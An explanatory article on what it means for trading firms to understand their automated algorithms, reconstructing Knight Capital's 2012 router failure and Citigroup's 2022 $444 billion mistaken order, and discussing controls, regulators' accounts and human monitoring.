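# What algorithmic trading failures show about organizations that stop understanding their own automated decisions

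## What does it mean for a trading firm to understand its own algorithms?

A trading algorithm is software that decides when, where, at what price or in what size to send orders for shares, futures and other financial instruments, without a person approving each order. Banks, brokers and hedge funds use these algorithms, as do proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money rather than for clients. According to the legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney, computers that automatically match buy and sell orders mostly replaced face-to-face and telephone dealing in US shares within about fifteen years. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types of it may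 make periods of unusual stress worse.

Trading software acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body who answers for what it does. This may be the firm's owners, its senior managers or its clients. When Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 on trades that nobody there had wanted, the principals had to bear the loss and account for it. Specifying what a firm must do to understand its own algorithms is harder than agreeing that it should, and it helps to know what the software does from day to day.

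### One order, from customer to exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 50,000 shares trading at about $20 each. The order's notional value is the number of shares times the price, here $1 million. For futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, the calculation also includes the contract's multiplier. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, mention a fund's sale of 75,000 futures on the S&P 500 share index in May 2010, worth $4.1 billion. Each contract was worth nearly $55,000 because the multiplier is $50 per index point.

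The pension fund's order arrives in the broker's order management system, which records what each customer asked for and how much remains to be filled. This full order is called the parent order. Sending all 50,000 shares to an exchange at once would reveal that someone is buying a large amount and push the price up. So the broker passes the parent order to an order router, a program that splits it into smaller child orders, perhaps a hundred of 500 shares each, and sends those out.

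The router also chooses where to send each child order. Trading in US shares used to concentrate on the exchange that listed them, but Min and Borch now count thirteen national stock exchanges and more than 40 alternative venues. Each exchange keeps an order book, an electronic record of all the orders from people and programs to buy or sell a given security there. Suppose the cheapest offer in the book is 300 shares at $20.01. It probably comes from a market maker, a firm that continually quotes a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and earns the difference. The exchange's computer matches those 300 shares with the child order. The child order's other 200 shares wait in the book until another seller arrives or the router cancels them and tries elsewhere.

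A confirmation then goes back to the broker, and the router subtracts 300 from what it still has to buy before it sends more. Without this subtraction, the router would keep sending orders after it had bought the full amount.

Real orders take more complicated routes than this one. Only 27% of UK share trading by value went through central order books in October 2026, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, reported by Jakubowski (2026) in the trade publication *FOW*. But the simple path shows why nobody approves child orders one at a time. Min and Borch note that the fastest algorithms respond to a change in the order book within millionths or even billionths of a second. A manager can't understand each decision as it happens, so any understanding the firm has must be of the system that makes them.

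### Describing, predicting, explaining

Understanding a trading algorithm involves three separate abilities: describing what it is doing now, predicting how it will behave, and explaining why it made a given decision. Describing it requires a live and accurate view of orders and positions. Predicting its behavior requires knowledge of its rules, some testing, and a fair idea of the conditions it will meet. Explaining a decision requires a record of what information the algorithm had at that moment and what it did with it.

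An invented broker, Alder, can show how a firm can have one of these without another. At 10:40 one morning Alder is halfway through the pension fund's order when its router stops sending child orders to one of the exchanges.

The head trader sees this at once, because her screen shows 25,000 shares bought, 25,000 still to buy, and no orders on their way to that exchange. She can describe exactly what the router is doing, but she does not know why it is doing it or whether it will stop.

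A colleague at the next desk tells her not to worry. For months he has watched the router drop an exchange on busy mornings, and it always comes back in about ten minutes. This time it comes back at 10:50. He can predict the router's behavior from habit, at least on mornings like the ones he has seen, but if conditions changed he would have no way of knowing that his predictions were no longer reliable.

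The next day an engineer finds the reason in the log. Years ago a programmer who has since left wrote a rule that drops any exchange whose confirmations take longer than 50 milliseconds, and at 10:40 they were taking 53. The engineer can now explain the decision completely. But she is working from yesterday's records, so she can't say what the router is doing this minute. She also can't say when it will next drop an exchange, because the delays depend on how many orders other firms are sending.

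If Alder's chief executive asked each of them whether the firm understood its router, all three could honestly say yes.

Simple rules help a good deal in explaining an algorithm's decisions, but less in predicting their results. According to Min and Borch, most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still carry out instructions that people wrote, though learned strategies, the trading rules that a machine-learning system derives from data, are gaining ground. Someone once had a reason for each written rule, which may never have been true of a learned strategy. Min and Borch point out that even algorithms with fixed, human-written responses often produce unpredictable patterns once they react to each other, so a firm may know every line of its own code and still be wrong about what will happen when it trades.

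Regulators also ask firms to understand their algorithms, though in rather loose terms. According to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate". The FCA found that their technical knowledge varied between firms, and that where it was weak, they had limited ability to challenge what the algorithms did. It praised firms that kept an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behavior. Such an inventory helps staff predict what an algorithm will do and compare its actual behavior with the description, but it doesn't show what the algorithm is doing at a given moment.

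### Stopping the harm without knowing the cause

Containment means stopping or limiting the harm a system does, whether or not anyone understands the system. Suppose Alder's router does lose count and keeps buying after it has filled the pension fund's order. Alder has set a ceiling of 60,000 shares a day on that account, and an automatic check rejects every child order beyond it. The broker ends up with 10,000 excess shares, worth about $200,000, which it can resell at a modest loss. Nobody has found the fault, so it will still be in the router the next day.

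A firm can also understand a fault fully and still be unable to stop it. Suppose there is no ceiling, and the engineer recognizes the fault within a minute of the first surplus order. The only way to stop the router is to cut off every customer at once. She doesn't have the authority to do that, and the person who does isn't answering the phone, so Alder keeps buying shares.

Containment does need a little understanding. To choose the figure of 60,000 sensibly, somebody at Alder had to know roughly what the fund's normal orders look like. Whoever stops a system by hand has to be able to describe what it is doing well enough to see that it should stop. But both tasks require far less understanding than explaining the fault would, so a firm can contain software that none of its managers could explain.

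Three controls come up in almost every account of a trading failure. A pre-trade limit automatically rejects an order before it reaches the market if the order breaks a set limit on size, price or exposure. It is a hard block if the trader cannot override it and a soft block if the trader can. A kill switch cancels a system's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of orders, changes and decisions that someone can use to reconstruct events. Limits and kill switches can contain a failure, but an audit trail only helps explain it afterwards, provided that the record is complete and somebody at the firm can read it.

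Two sets of rules require firms to have such controls. The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires US brokers to control the risks of sending orders to markets. RTS 6, an EU technical standard, sets organizational requirements for firms that use algorithmic trading, and the UK has kept it in its own law, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

### What regulators' accounts are worth as evidence

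Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from post-mortems written by firms or regulators. Regulators have the great advantage of access to internal records. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) draws on the firm's automated internal e-mails, the limit on one of its internal accounts, and what a risk-monitoring screen displayed and left out. Trading firms are secretive, and few would give such information to a researcher or a journalist, so without documents like this one the history of the subject would be mostly rumor.

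Settled SEC orders still need careful reading. Knight consented to its order "without admitting or denying the findings", except on the SEC's jurisdiction, and the SEC usually doesn't require firms that settle to admit anything. From 1972 it also refused to settle any case involving a sanction unless the other side promised not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC dropped that policy in May 2026, in *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), and said it would not enforce existing promises. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had challenged the policy in court. In *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, which Cato published, Neily (2026) argues that the policy silenced the people best placed to criticize the agency.

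Cato has taken a side in this argument, and the promise of silence had limits. It did not cover testimony, or the positions a firm took in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party. The SEC also knew of no case it had tried to reopen because of a public denial. Even so, for more than fifty years a reader of a settled order usually had only the SEC's account. The SEC itself says that settling means giving up the chance to obtain findings of fact. The "findings" in a settled order are allegations that the agency believed it could prove and the firm chose not to contest.

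These documents can still be reliable on times and quantities, which records can settle. A firm with good lawyers has every reason to object to a wrong date or order count before it signs. The documents are less reliable on matters of judgment, such as whether a control was "reasonably designed", the test in the Market Access Rule, which a trial would have had to decide. It seems sensible to rely on them for what happened and in what order, and to be more cautious about their conclusions about why.

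Hindsight adds to that problem. The SEC published its order on Knight more than fourteen months after the event, when everyone knew which of the morning's many signals had mattered. An e-mail that nobody opened looks like a missed warning once the money has been lost. To judge how serious the lapse was, a reader would want to know how many similar e-mails the same people had safely ignored in the previous year, but an enforcement order doesn't need to include that. The lawyers who draft it have to show that the firm broke a rule. When the rule requires controls, they naturally focus on missing controls and have less room to explain why sensible people had accepted the arrangement for so long.

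The published cases can't show how often firms lose track of their own systems, because some failures are never made public. The SEC brings a case only when its investigation indicates a violation, so a mishap that broke no rule, or that somebody caught in time, leaves no public document. The lawyer Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the agency now puts fraud ahead of technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically as a result. A broker whose router malfunctions through carelessness has usually committed no fraud, so the next failure like Knight's might not get an order of its own. The FCA sometimes deals with such problems collectively. In November 2026 it warned wholesale banks to strengthen their trading controls after finding failures that had led to unintended positions and to monitoring gaps that went undetected,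 as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*. A general warning like this shows that the failures continue, but it doesn't give enough detail for anyone to learn how they happened.

Interviews and fieldwork fill part of the gap, because researchers can visit a firm on a day when nothing is going wrong. Min and Borch, with colleagues, carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades only on learned strategies, three times for a couple of days each. Its managers gave them 324 pages of confidential documents, including reports on incidents that never became public scandals. They thought no single informant could give a complete picture of how the firm responded to an incident, a difficulty Alder's chief executive would share, so they traced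 what each person involved had done.

This evidence has its own bias. Tyler Capital agreed to let the researchers name it, and its managers consider the firm a leader in risk management and hope to set an industry standard. Min and Borch say that they felt no pressure to flatter the firm and that staff spoke openly about what had gone wrong, but they also think it has probably gone further than most of its competitors. Their study is therefore better evidence of what a careful firm can do than of what an ordinary one does.

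The FCA review comes closer to describing ordinary firms, because it did not select firms for having had a failure. It covered ten proprietary trading firms of different sizes, starting with their written self-assessments and following up with data requests and meetings. But the FCA published no names and almost no numbers, so its finding that "some firms" had unclear procedures for testing and deploying their algorithms could mean two of the ten or six.

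## What happened inside Knight Capital on 1 August 2012?

In 2012, Knight Capital's trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, according to the SEC, and its order router, SMARS, accounted for one percent or more of the national total. The firm had 1,418 employees and executed trades for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade, according to Popper's New York Times article *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders set off trades in more than 397 million shares.

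### A program that nobody had used since 2003

Knight once used a SMARS function called Power Peg to fill orders. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it.

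In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps so they could use it for another application. Nobody tested afterwards whether Power Peg would still stop when it should. It would not have, but the fault did no harm for seven years because no order called for Power Peg.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then planned a Retail Liquidity Program, which was meant to get small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, about four weeks before it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. It intended to delete Power Peg at the same time and reuse Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that came with an order, so that "yes" would start the new code instead of Power Peg.

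Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived. SMARS ran on eight servers, and from 27 July Knight installed the code on a few of them at a time over several days, but a technician missed one. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. When the program opened, flagged orders started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

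### An order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer asks to buy 1,000 shares at about $20 each, and the router sends child orders of 100 shares. On an updated server, the number of shares left to buy falls by 100 with each confirmation. After ten confirmations it reaches zero and the router stops. The customer has 1,000 shares for about $20,000.

The eighth server also starts by sending a child order for 100 shares, which an exchange fills. But the counter is no longer where Power Peg can use it, so the count stays at zero and the order still looks completely unfilled. Power Peg therefore keeps sending child orders.

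| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Left to buy, updated server | Left to buy, eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 (stops) | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,100 | | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | | 1,000 |

The SEC does not give the count that resulted from the misplaced counter, so the zero is an assumption, but any count that never rises would have the same result. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

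The 212 real parent orders produced more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,480 a second, averaging about 100 shares each. Spread evenly, that is almost 18,900 executions per parent order, or seven a second. At that rate, Knight would have filled the customer's 1,000-share order in under two seconds. By the end of the 45 minutes, it would have bought nearly 1.9 million shares in response to that one order, for about $38 million.

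Knight finished with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It was also short by about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Presumably some of the 212 customers had been buying and others selling.

The loss of more than $460 million was about 7% of those two positions combined, and came from the prices at which Knight opened and closed them. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's own trades made up more than half of the volume during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that shares in Wizzard Software, a tiny company, rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Knight then had to sell the shares it had bought at inflated prices, after its own buying had stopped. Popper put the loss at about $10 million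 a minute.

### What the staff could see

The first sign came before the market opened, when SMARS processed some customer orders for the new program that were meant for early trading. From about 8:01, an internal system sent automated e-mails that referred to SMARS and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of them by the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and according to the SEC its staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

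The e-mails named the program at fault, which the staff would spend the next hour trying to identify. But they were a weaker warning than this suggests. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier, so staff could have read a message that it was "disabled" as good news. To see the danger, a reader had to know what Power Peg was and wonder why its name was appearing in system messages that morning. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post by the web engineer John Allspaw on the blog Kitchen Soap, asks whether the people who got such messages trusted them, a question the SEC's order does not answer.

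Soon after trading began, senior staff realized something was wrong because a large volume of positions was building up in an account called the 33 Account. Knight used this account to hold several kinds of positions temporarily, including trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The surplus shares went there because their parent orders were already full. But since the account collected positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell what the new positions were or which system had produced them.

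PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, made it harder for staff to see what was happening. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it ran late when volume was high, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. It did not send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure or display account limits. The person watching had to remember that the 33 Account had a $2 million limit to see that Knight had exceeded it.

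According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, officials on the NYSE trading floor noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight that it was the source. So Knight's staff knew, or could have known, that the orders were theirs, but they still had to work out which program was sending them.

### The rollback

Knight had no procedures for an incident of this kind. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading. The SEC later said that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At some point the staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

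Uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that had been handling orders correctly left them with the old code, which included Power Peg. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so parent orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw defends the decision to go back to the old software. He argues that an engineer who sees a problem after installing new software will naturally think of restoring the last version that worked, and he finds it odd to treat this as surprising. His defense is reasonable, because the trouble started the same morning the new code went into use. But the staff apparently did not know that the old version had behaved well for years only because no order had carried the flag. Orders now did carry it, so the staff wrongly predicted what the router would do next, even though they were following a rule of thumb that works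 well for most engineers.

The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or how many of the 212 orders came after it, so the rollback's share of the loss is unknown.

Knight also linked the problem to the new software in its first public account. *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (Mondo Visione, 2012) quotes a quarterly filing of 9 August, in which the firm said that the problem was "related to the installation that day of trading software" and that it had since removed this software. According to the SEC's later account, installation had begun on 27 July, and the new code worked properly on every server that had it. Readers of the filing, however, would have concluded that the new code had malfunctioned and that removing it had helped. The filing's wording may only reflect lawyers' caution, but Knight had just begun its internal review and may still not have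 had the explanation a week after the event.

### The controls Knight did have

Knight checked orders for errors in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, but all these checks came before SMARS. They correctly passed 212 ordinary customer orders. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Its cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the open for the opening auction. The $2 million limit on the 33 Account was not connected to any system that could block orders, though a working limit of that size would have halted SMARS almost at once.

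Knight had not set the router to shut down automatically at a profit-and-loss limit, although the SEC mentions in a footnote that one of the firm's trading groups had strategies that did.

The finance professor J. R. Varma thinks the SEC asked too much here. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, on jrvarma.in, he argues that code that only receives input from other code would not normally repeat the checks, just as a bank's software doesn't ask for the customer's password again at every step. The comparison works for checks on orders entering the router, but less well for checks on orders leaving it, because SMARS created new orders that earlier checks could not have covered. The Market Access Rule, which had applied to Knight since July 2011, also requires controls that prevent duplicate orders and orders beyond the firm's capital limits.

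Knight had assessed itself against that rule before it took effect and concluded that it complied. Staff from compliance, technology and the business units mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or take into account that PMON could not stop an order. When the SEC (2013) announced the case, Daniel Hawke, who headed its market abuse unit, said that a broker should ask of each component of each system what would happen if it failed and what would limit the harm.

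The rule also required a written description of the controls, which Knight struggled to produce. Its first list was incomplete. The compliance department's September 2011 narrative left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. The January 2012 draft covered some of that group's work but omitted the Lead Market Making desk, which Knight added only in July 2012. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate any controls. Some reviewers disagreed about whether the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

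In March 2012 the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the annual certification. It should have said that Knight's controls and procedures complied with the rule, but it said that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error, and that Joyce had not noticed it and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar mistake, and they all also believed that Knight complied.

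The SEC treated the certification's wording as a violation, but better wording would have made little difference, because nine people would then have certified something that the SEC later found to be untrue. They were relying on reviews that had never covered the router. The chief executive also knew that staff were still revising the description of the controls, which might have made him wonder how anyone could vouch for those controls.

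Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011. It ran a disaster recovery test with made-up data one weekend, and on Monday morning its Lead Market Making desk was still using that data to generate quotes. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, changed it to stop quoting after an execution, and added the test data to a checklist. These sensible repairs all dealt with the system that had just failed. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them.

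Allspaw, writing on Kitchen Soap, calls this hindsight, because after any disaster an investigator can find some earlier event that looks like a sign. That is true of a single e-mail, but it is less convincing for a loss of $7.5 million, which would have got managers' attention at the time. The loss also involved unwanted automated orders from a desk that Knight had not yet included in its own description of its controls.

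### Would a second technician have prevented it?

The SEC believed that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the whole event. This lesson, the best known from the case, is worth testing.

If a second technician had found the missed server on 31 July and installed the new code, which replaced Power Peg, all eight servers would have handled the flagged orders correctly the next morning. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests another way for Power Peg to have started that day, so the claim holds to this extent.

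The SEC wrote only that a second technician "could have" found the missed server. Whether she would have depends on what she checked. The new code was installed on a few servers at a time over several days. If she had only confirmed that the servers on each day's list had the new code, she could have approved every batch without checking the one that was never listed. Comparing the code on all eight servers would have exposed the difference immediately. Allspaw asks what made the first technician confident that the job was complete. Without knowing that, one can't tell whether a colleague would have been just as confident.

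The rollback raises a more serious doubt, because a successful double-check would have prevented the failure of 1 August but left Knight with a dangerous way of undoing the change. If Knight had updated all eight servers correctly and an unrelated bug had appeared in the new code on the first morning, the staff would probably have uninstalled the code, as they did in fact. Power Peg would then have returned on all eight servers, with flagged orders coming in and the counter still broken.

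Deleting Power Peg in 2003 or testing it in 2005 would have dealt with the fault directly. Varma ranks the failures similarly on jrvarma.in. He considers the missing test in 2005 the biggest and the missing reviewer "perhaps least egregious". He also notes that the two earlier lapses came before the Market Access Rule existed, and suspects that the SEC padded its list of other failings because it found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million over one uncopied file. The SEC did have a reason to stress whatever broke the rule, but the missing check on the router's output was a practical failing as well as a legal one.

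Allspaw goes further on Kitchen Soap, arguing that lists of what people could have done don't explain why they did what they did, and that nobody should use the SEC's order as a post-mortem at all. His complaint about missing explanations is fair, because the order leaves out why the programmers thought it safe to move the counter without a test, and who chose the rollback and on what evidence. He also suggests that words like "appropriate" only describe the outcome, so that Knight's controls would have counted as appropriate the day before. But the limit on the 33 Account was already disconnected then, and anyone who had asked what would stop the router could have found that out. A reader who signed as JC made a similar point in reply to Allspaw, writing that software reviews are fine but a router also needs an independent check between it and the market.

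Min and Borch connect Knight with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that some systems will have accidents whatever their managers do, because their parts interact unexpectedly and leave too little time for anyone to step in. The theory describes the origin of the failure rather well. Leaving old code in place, moving a counter, reusing a flag and missing a server were four ordinary events spread over nine years, and probably nobody knew about all of them. The theory explains the size of the loss less well, because the complexity of SMARS did not prevent Knight from limiting how much it could trade.

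### What became of the firm

Knight had to keep most of the trades. City A.M. reported that the NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called the event "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in a bulletin by the law firm CMS (*SEC*, 2012). But she thought that fixed rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had at least given the market certainty.

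The next day Knight announced a loss of $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million for the entire previous quarter. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the failure and another 63% on the day of the announcement, according to Popper. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the pre-tax loss from the failure and its related costs at $461.1 million, out of a total pre-tax loss of $602.9 million for the quarter.

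On 6 August, a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million. They included the investment bank Jefferies, the rival trading firm GETCO and Knight's own customer TD Ameritrade, according to Knight Capital Group (2012). In return they received preferred stock that they could convert into about 73% of the company, which would leave existing shareholders with about a quarter. A deal of that size would normally have needed a shareholder vote, but Knight Capital Group (2012) explained in its notice of the transaction that its audit committee had decided to go without one because the delay would have put the firm's survival at risk.

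Knight said the faulty orders had not harmed its customers, but many of them reduced their business with the firm anyway. Its trading volume in August was down by just over a third, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* shows a pre-tax loss of $536.7 million for the full year, after a profit of $187.1 million in 2011.

Knight merged with GETCO in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. That October, Knight settled the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule, agreeing to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. Virtu Financial, another electronic trading firm, completed its purchase of KCG for about $1.4 billion in July 2017 (Virtu Financial, 2017).

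## Why did warnings and human monitors not stop Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022?

Knight had no check on what its router sent to the market, and nobody read the e-mails that named the faulty program. Ten years later, the US bank Citigroup was much better equipped. Its London securities firm had limits on the size of orders, a pop-up that listed the limits an order had broken, and two teams that monitored trading in real time. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped most of it, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

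The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning of the order minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also covers the previous four years in its *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup settled with both regulators and received a 30% discount on its fines. The FCA (2024) said that the firm did not dispute its findings.

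### 58 million in the wrong box

A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices in many countries. Buying them would expose Citigroup to a fall in those prices, so on a public holiday in Britain, a trader set out to offset the risk by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European ones.

A spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to build the order was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered it directly into the order management system, PTE. PTE accepted the size of a basket, a group of shares traded together, as either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so PTE created a basket of 349 orders, one for each stock, worth $444 billion in all.

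The trader then checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. That price came from an external data feed, which was unavailable, so PTE used a default price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected, and on a sale the minus sign may not have looked odd. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them. A blank field would have been safer than the default price, because it would have given the trader a reason to look elsewhere.

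### 711 warnings in one list

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages, showing 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 of the messages came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader could choose either "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and chose to override.

The hard blocks rejected 58 orders, worth $248 billion, because each was for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares. Any one of the 65 hard-block messages should have been alarming, since no single stock in a $58 million basket could be worth $2 billion. But PTE mixed them with more than 600 soft warnings, and neither notice specifies whether any hard-block message was among the 18 lines the trader could see.

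The order triggered PTE's soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, which should have produced the most useful warning of all. But PTE lacked the market data to calculate the total, so the message showed only that the value could not be found. It was also at the bottom of the list. The missing data therefore weakened both the field the trader checked and the warning about the basket's size, two safeguards that looked separate.

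After the override, the trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total.

Both regulators reasonably criticize the design of the 711-line pop-up. The confirmation box's failure is harder to explain, because the box was short and accurate and showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. A better layout for the pop-up might therefore not have stopped the order.

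Habit is a likely explanation. In November 2020 a trader on the same Delta One desk closed a PTE pop-up about price limits and sent a $12.5 million basket. The limits were wrong because a software update meant for clients' orders had also changed how PTE handled the firm's own trades, and nobody had told the desk. The trader said this pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was small, but the episode shows that dismissing the warning was already routine eighteen months before the $444 billion order.

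Hospitals have had similar trouble with prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, because the alerts didn't apply to the patient. People get into the habit of ignoring warnings when most of them are wrong, because ignoring them is usually the right choice.

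### Where the $444 billion went

The two regulators give different figures for how much of the order got through because they measured it at different stages. The PRA gives the $196 billion of orders that PTE sent to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, while the FCA's announcement gives the $189 billion that reached the trading algorithm. According to the full FCA notice, CitiSmart refused seven orders, worth $7 billion, before the algorithm began trading.

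| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| PTE's hard blocks rejected | 58 | $248bn |
| PTE sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Algorithm began trading | 284 | $189bn |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

CitiSmart refused the seven orders because data were missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. In its announcement, the FCA credits Citigroup's controls with blocking $255 billion, but $7 billion of that was blocked partly because of the holiday.

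The trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which splits an order into smaller ones and spreads them over the day according to how much of the stock usually trades at each hour. Between 8:56:40 and 9:10:30 it sold $1.4 billion of shares, about $100 million a minute. That was less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

The algorithm's slow pace probably did more to limit the damage than the people monitoring it. This is an inference, because both notices describe how the algorithm sliced the orders, and the FCA adds that it did not send them all at once, but neither says that this reduced the loss. Nobody stopped the order for almost 14 minutes, so the loss depended on how much the software could sell in that time. If the trader had picked a strategy that sold immediately, orders worth many billions could have reached the exchanges before anyone looked at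 a screen. The algorithm sold slowly only because spreading out a large sale tends to get a better price.

CitiSmart's own controls also helped by suspending 242 orders while they were trading. The PRA counts 234 alerts about the rate of messages, so most of the suspensions probably came from a limit on how fast CitiSmart could send messages. Such a limit works even if nobody has noticed that the order is a mistake. The notices don't give enough detail to tell how much the suspensions helped compared with the slow schedule.

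Even $1.4 billion was a lot to sell on a holiday morning. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Sweden's main index fell 7.9%, according to *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* (Mellor, 2022). The two UK notices say only that the falls coincided with the orders, but Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* says that the orders caused a market disruption.

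### The teams that were watching

Citigroup's algorithmic service desk normally monitored orders from the firm's own traders. It was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. At 8:48, six minutes before the trader's mistake, it handed monitoring over to the electronic execution desk because of scheduled leave. That desk mainly watched clients' orders and did not usually monitor suspensions of internal orders.

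In six seconds from 8:56:40, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The PRA says the display showed that the orders all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on or report the suspensions that followed. When the market fell, clients asked the desk what was happening. It called other Citigroup trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although the evidence was on its own monitoring system.

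A separate risk and controls team watched for disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, so the team missed most of the order's value. The team e-mailed the electronic execution desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

Grouping the 284 alerts would have suited this case better than filtering them. Whoever sets a filter has to guess in advance which alerts will matter, while grouping only required recognizing that these were in effect all about the same event. A single message that one trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been hard to overlook.

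The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 9:07 they opened a risk screen to confirm that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. Instead, the screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

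The trader could recognize the problem because they knew what the screen should show. The staff on the covering desk didn't know what to expect, because they hadn't placed the order and were covering a stream of orders they didn't normally watch. Someone in that position can see many large orders without knowing that they are wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this kind of monitoring in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to watch for whatever goes wrong. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

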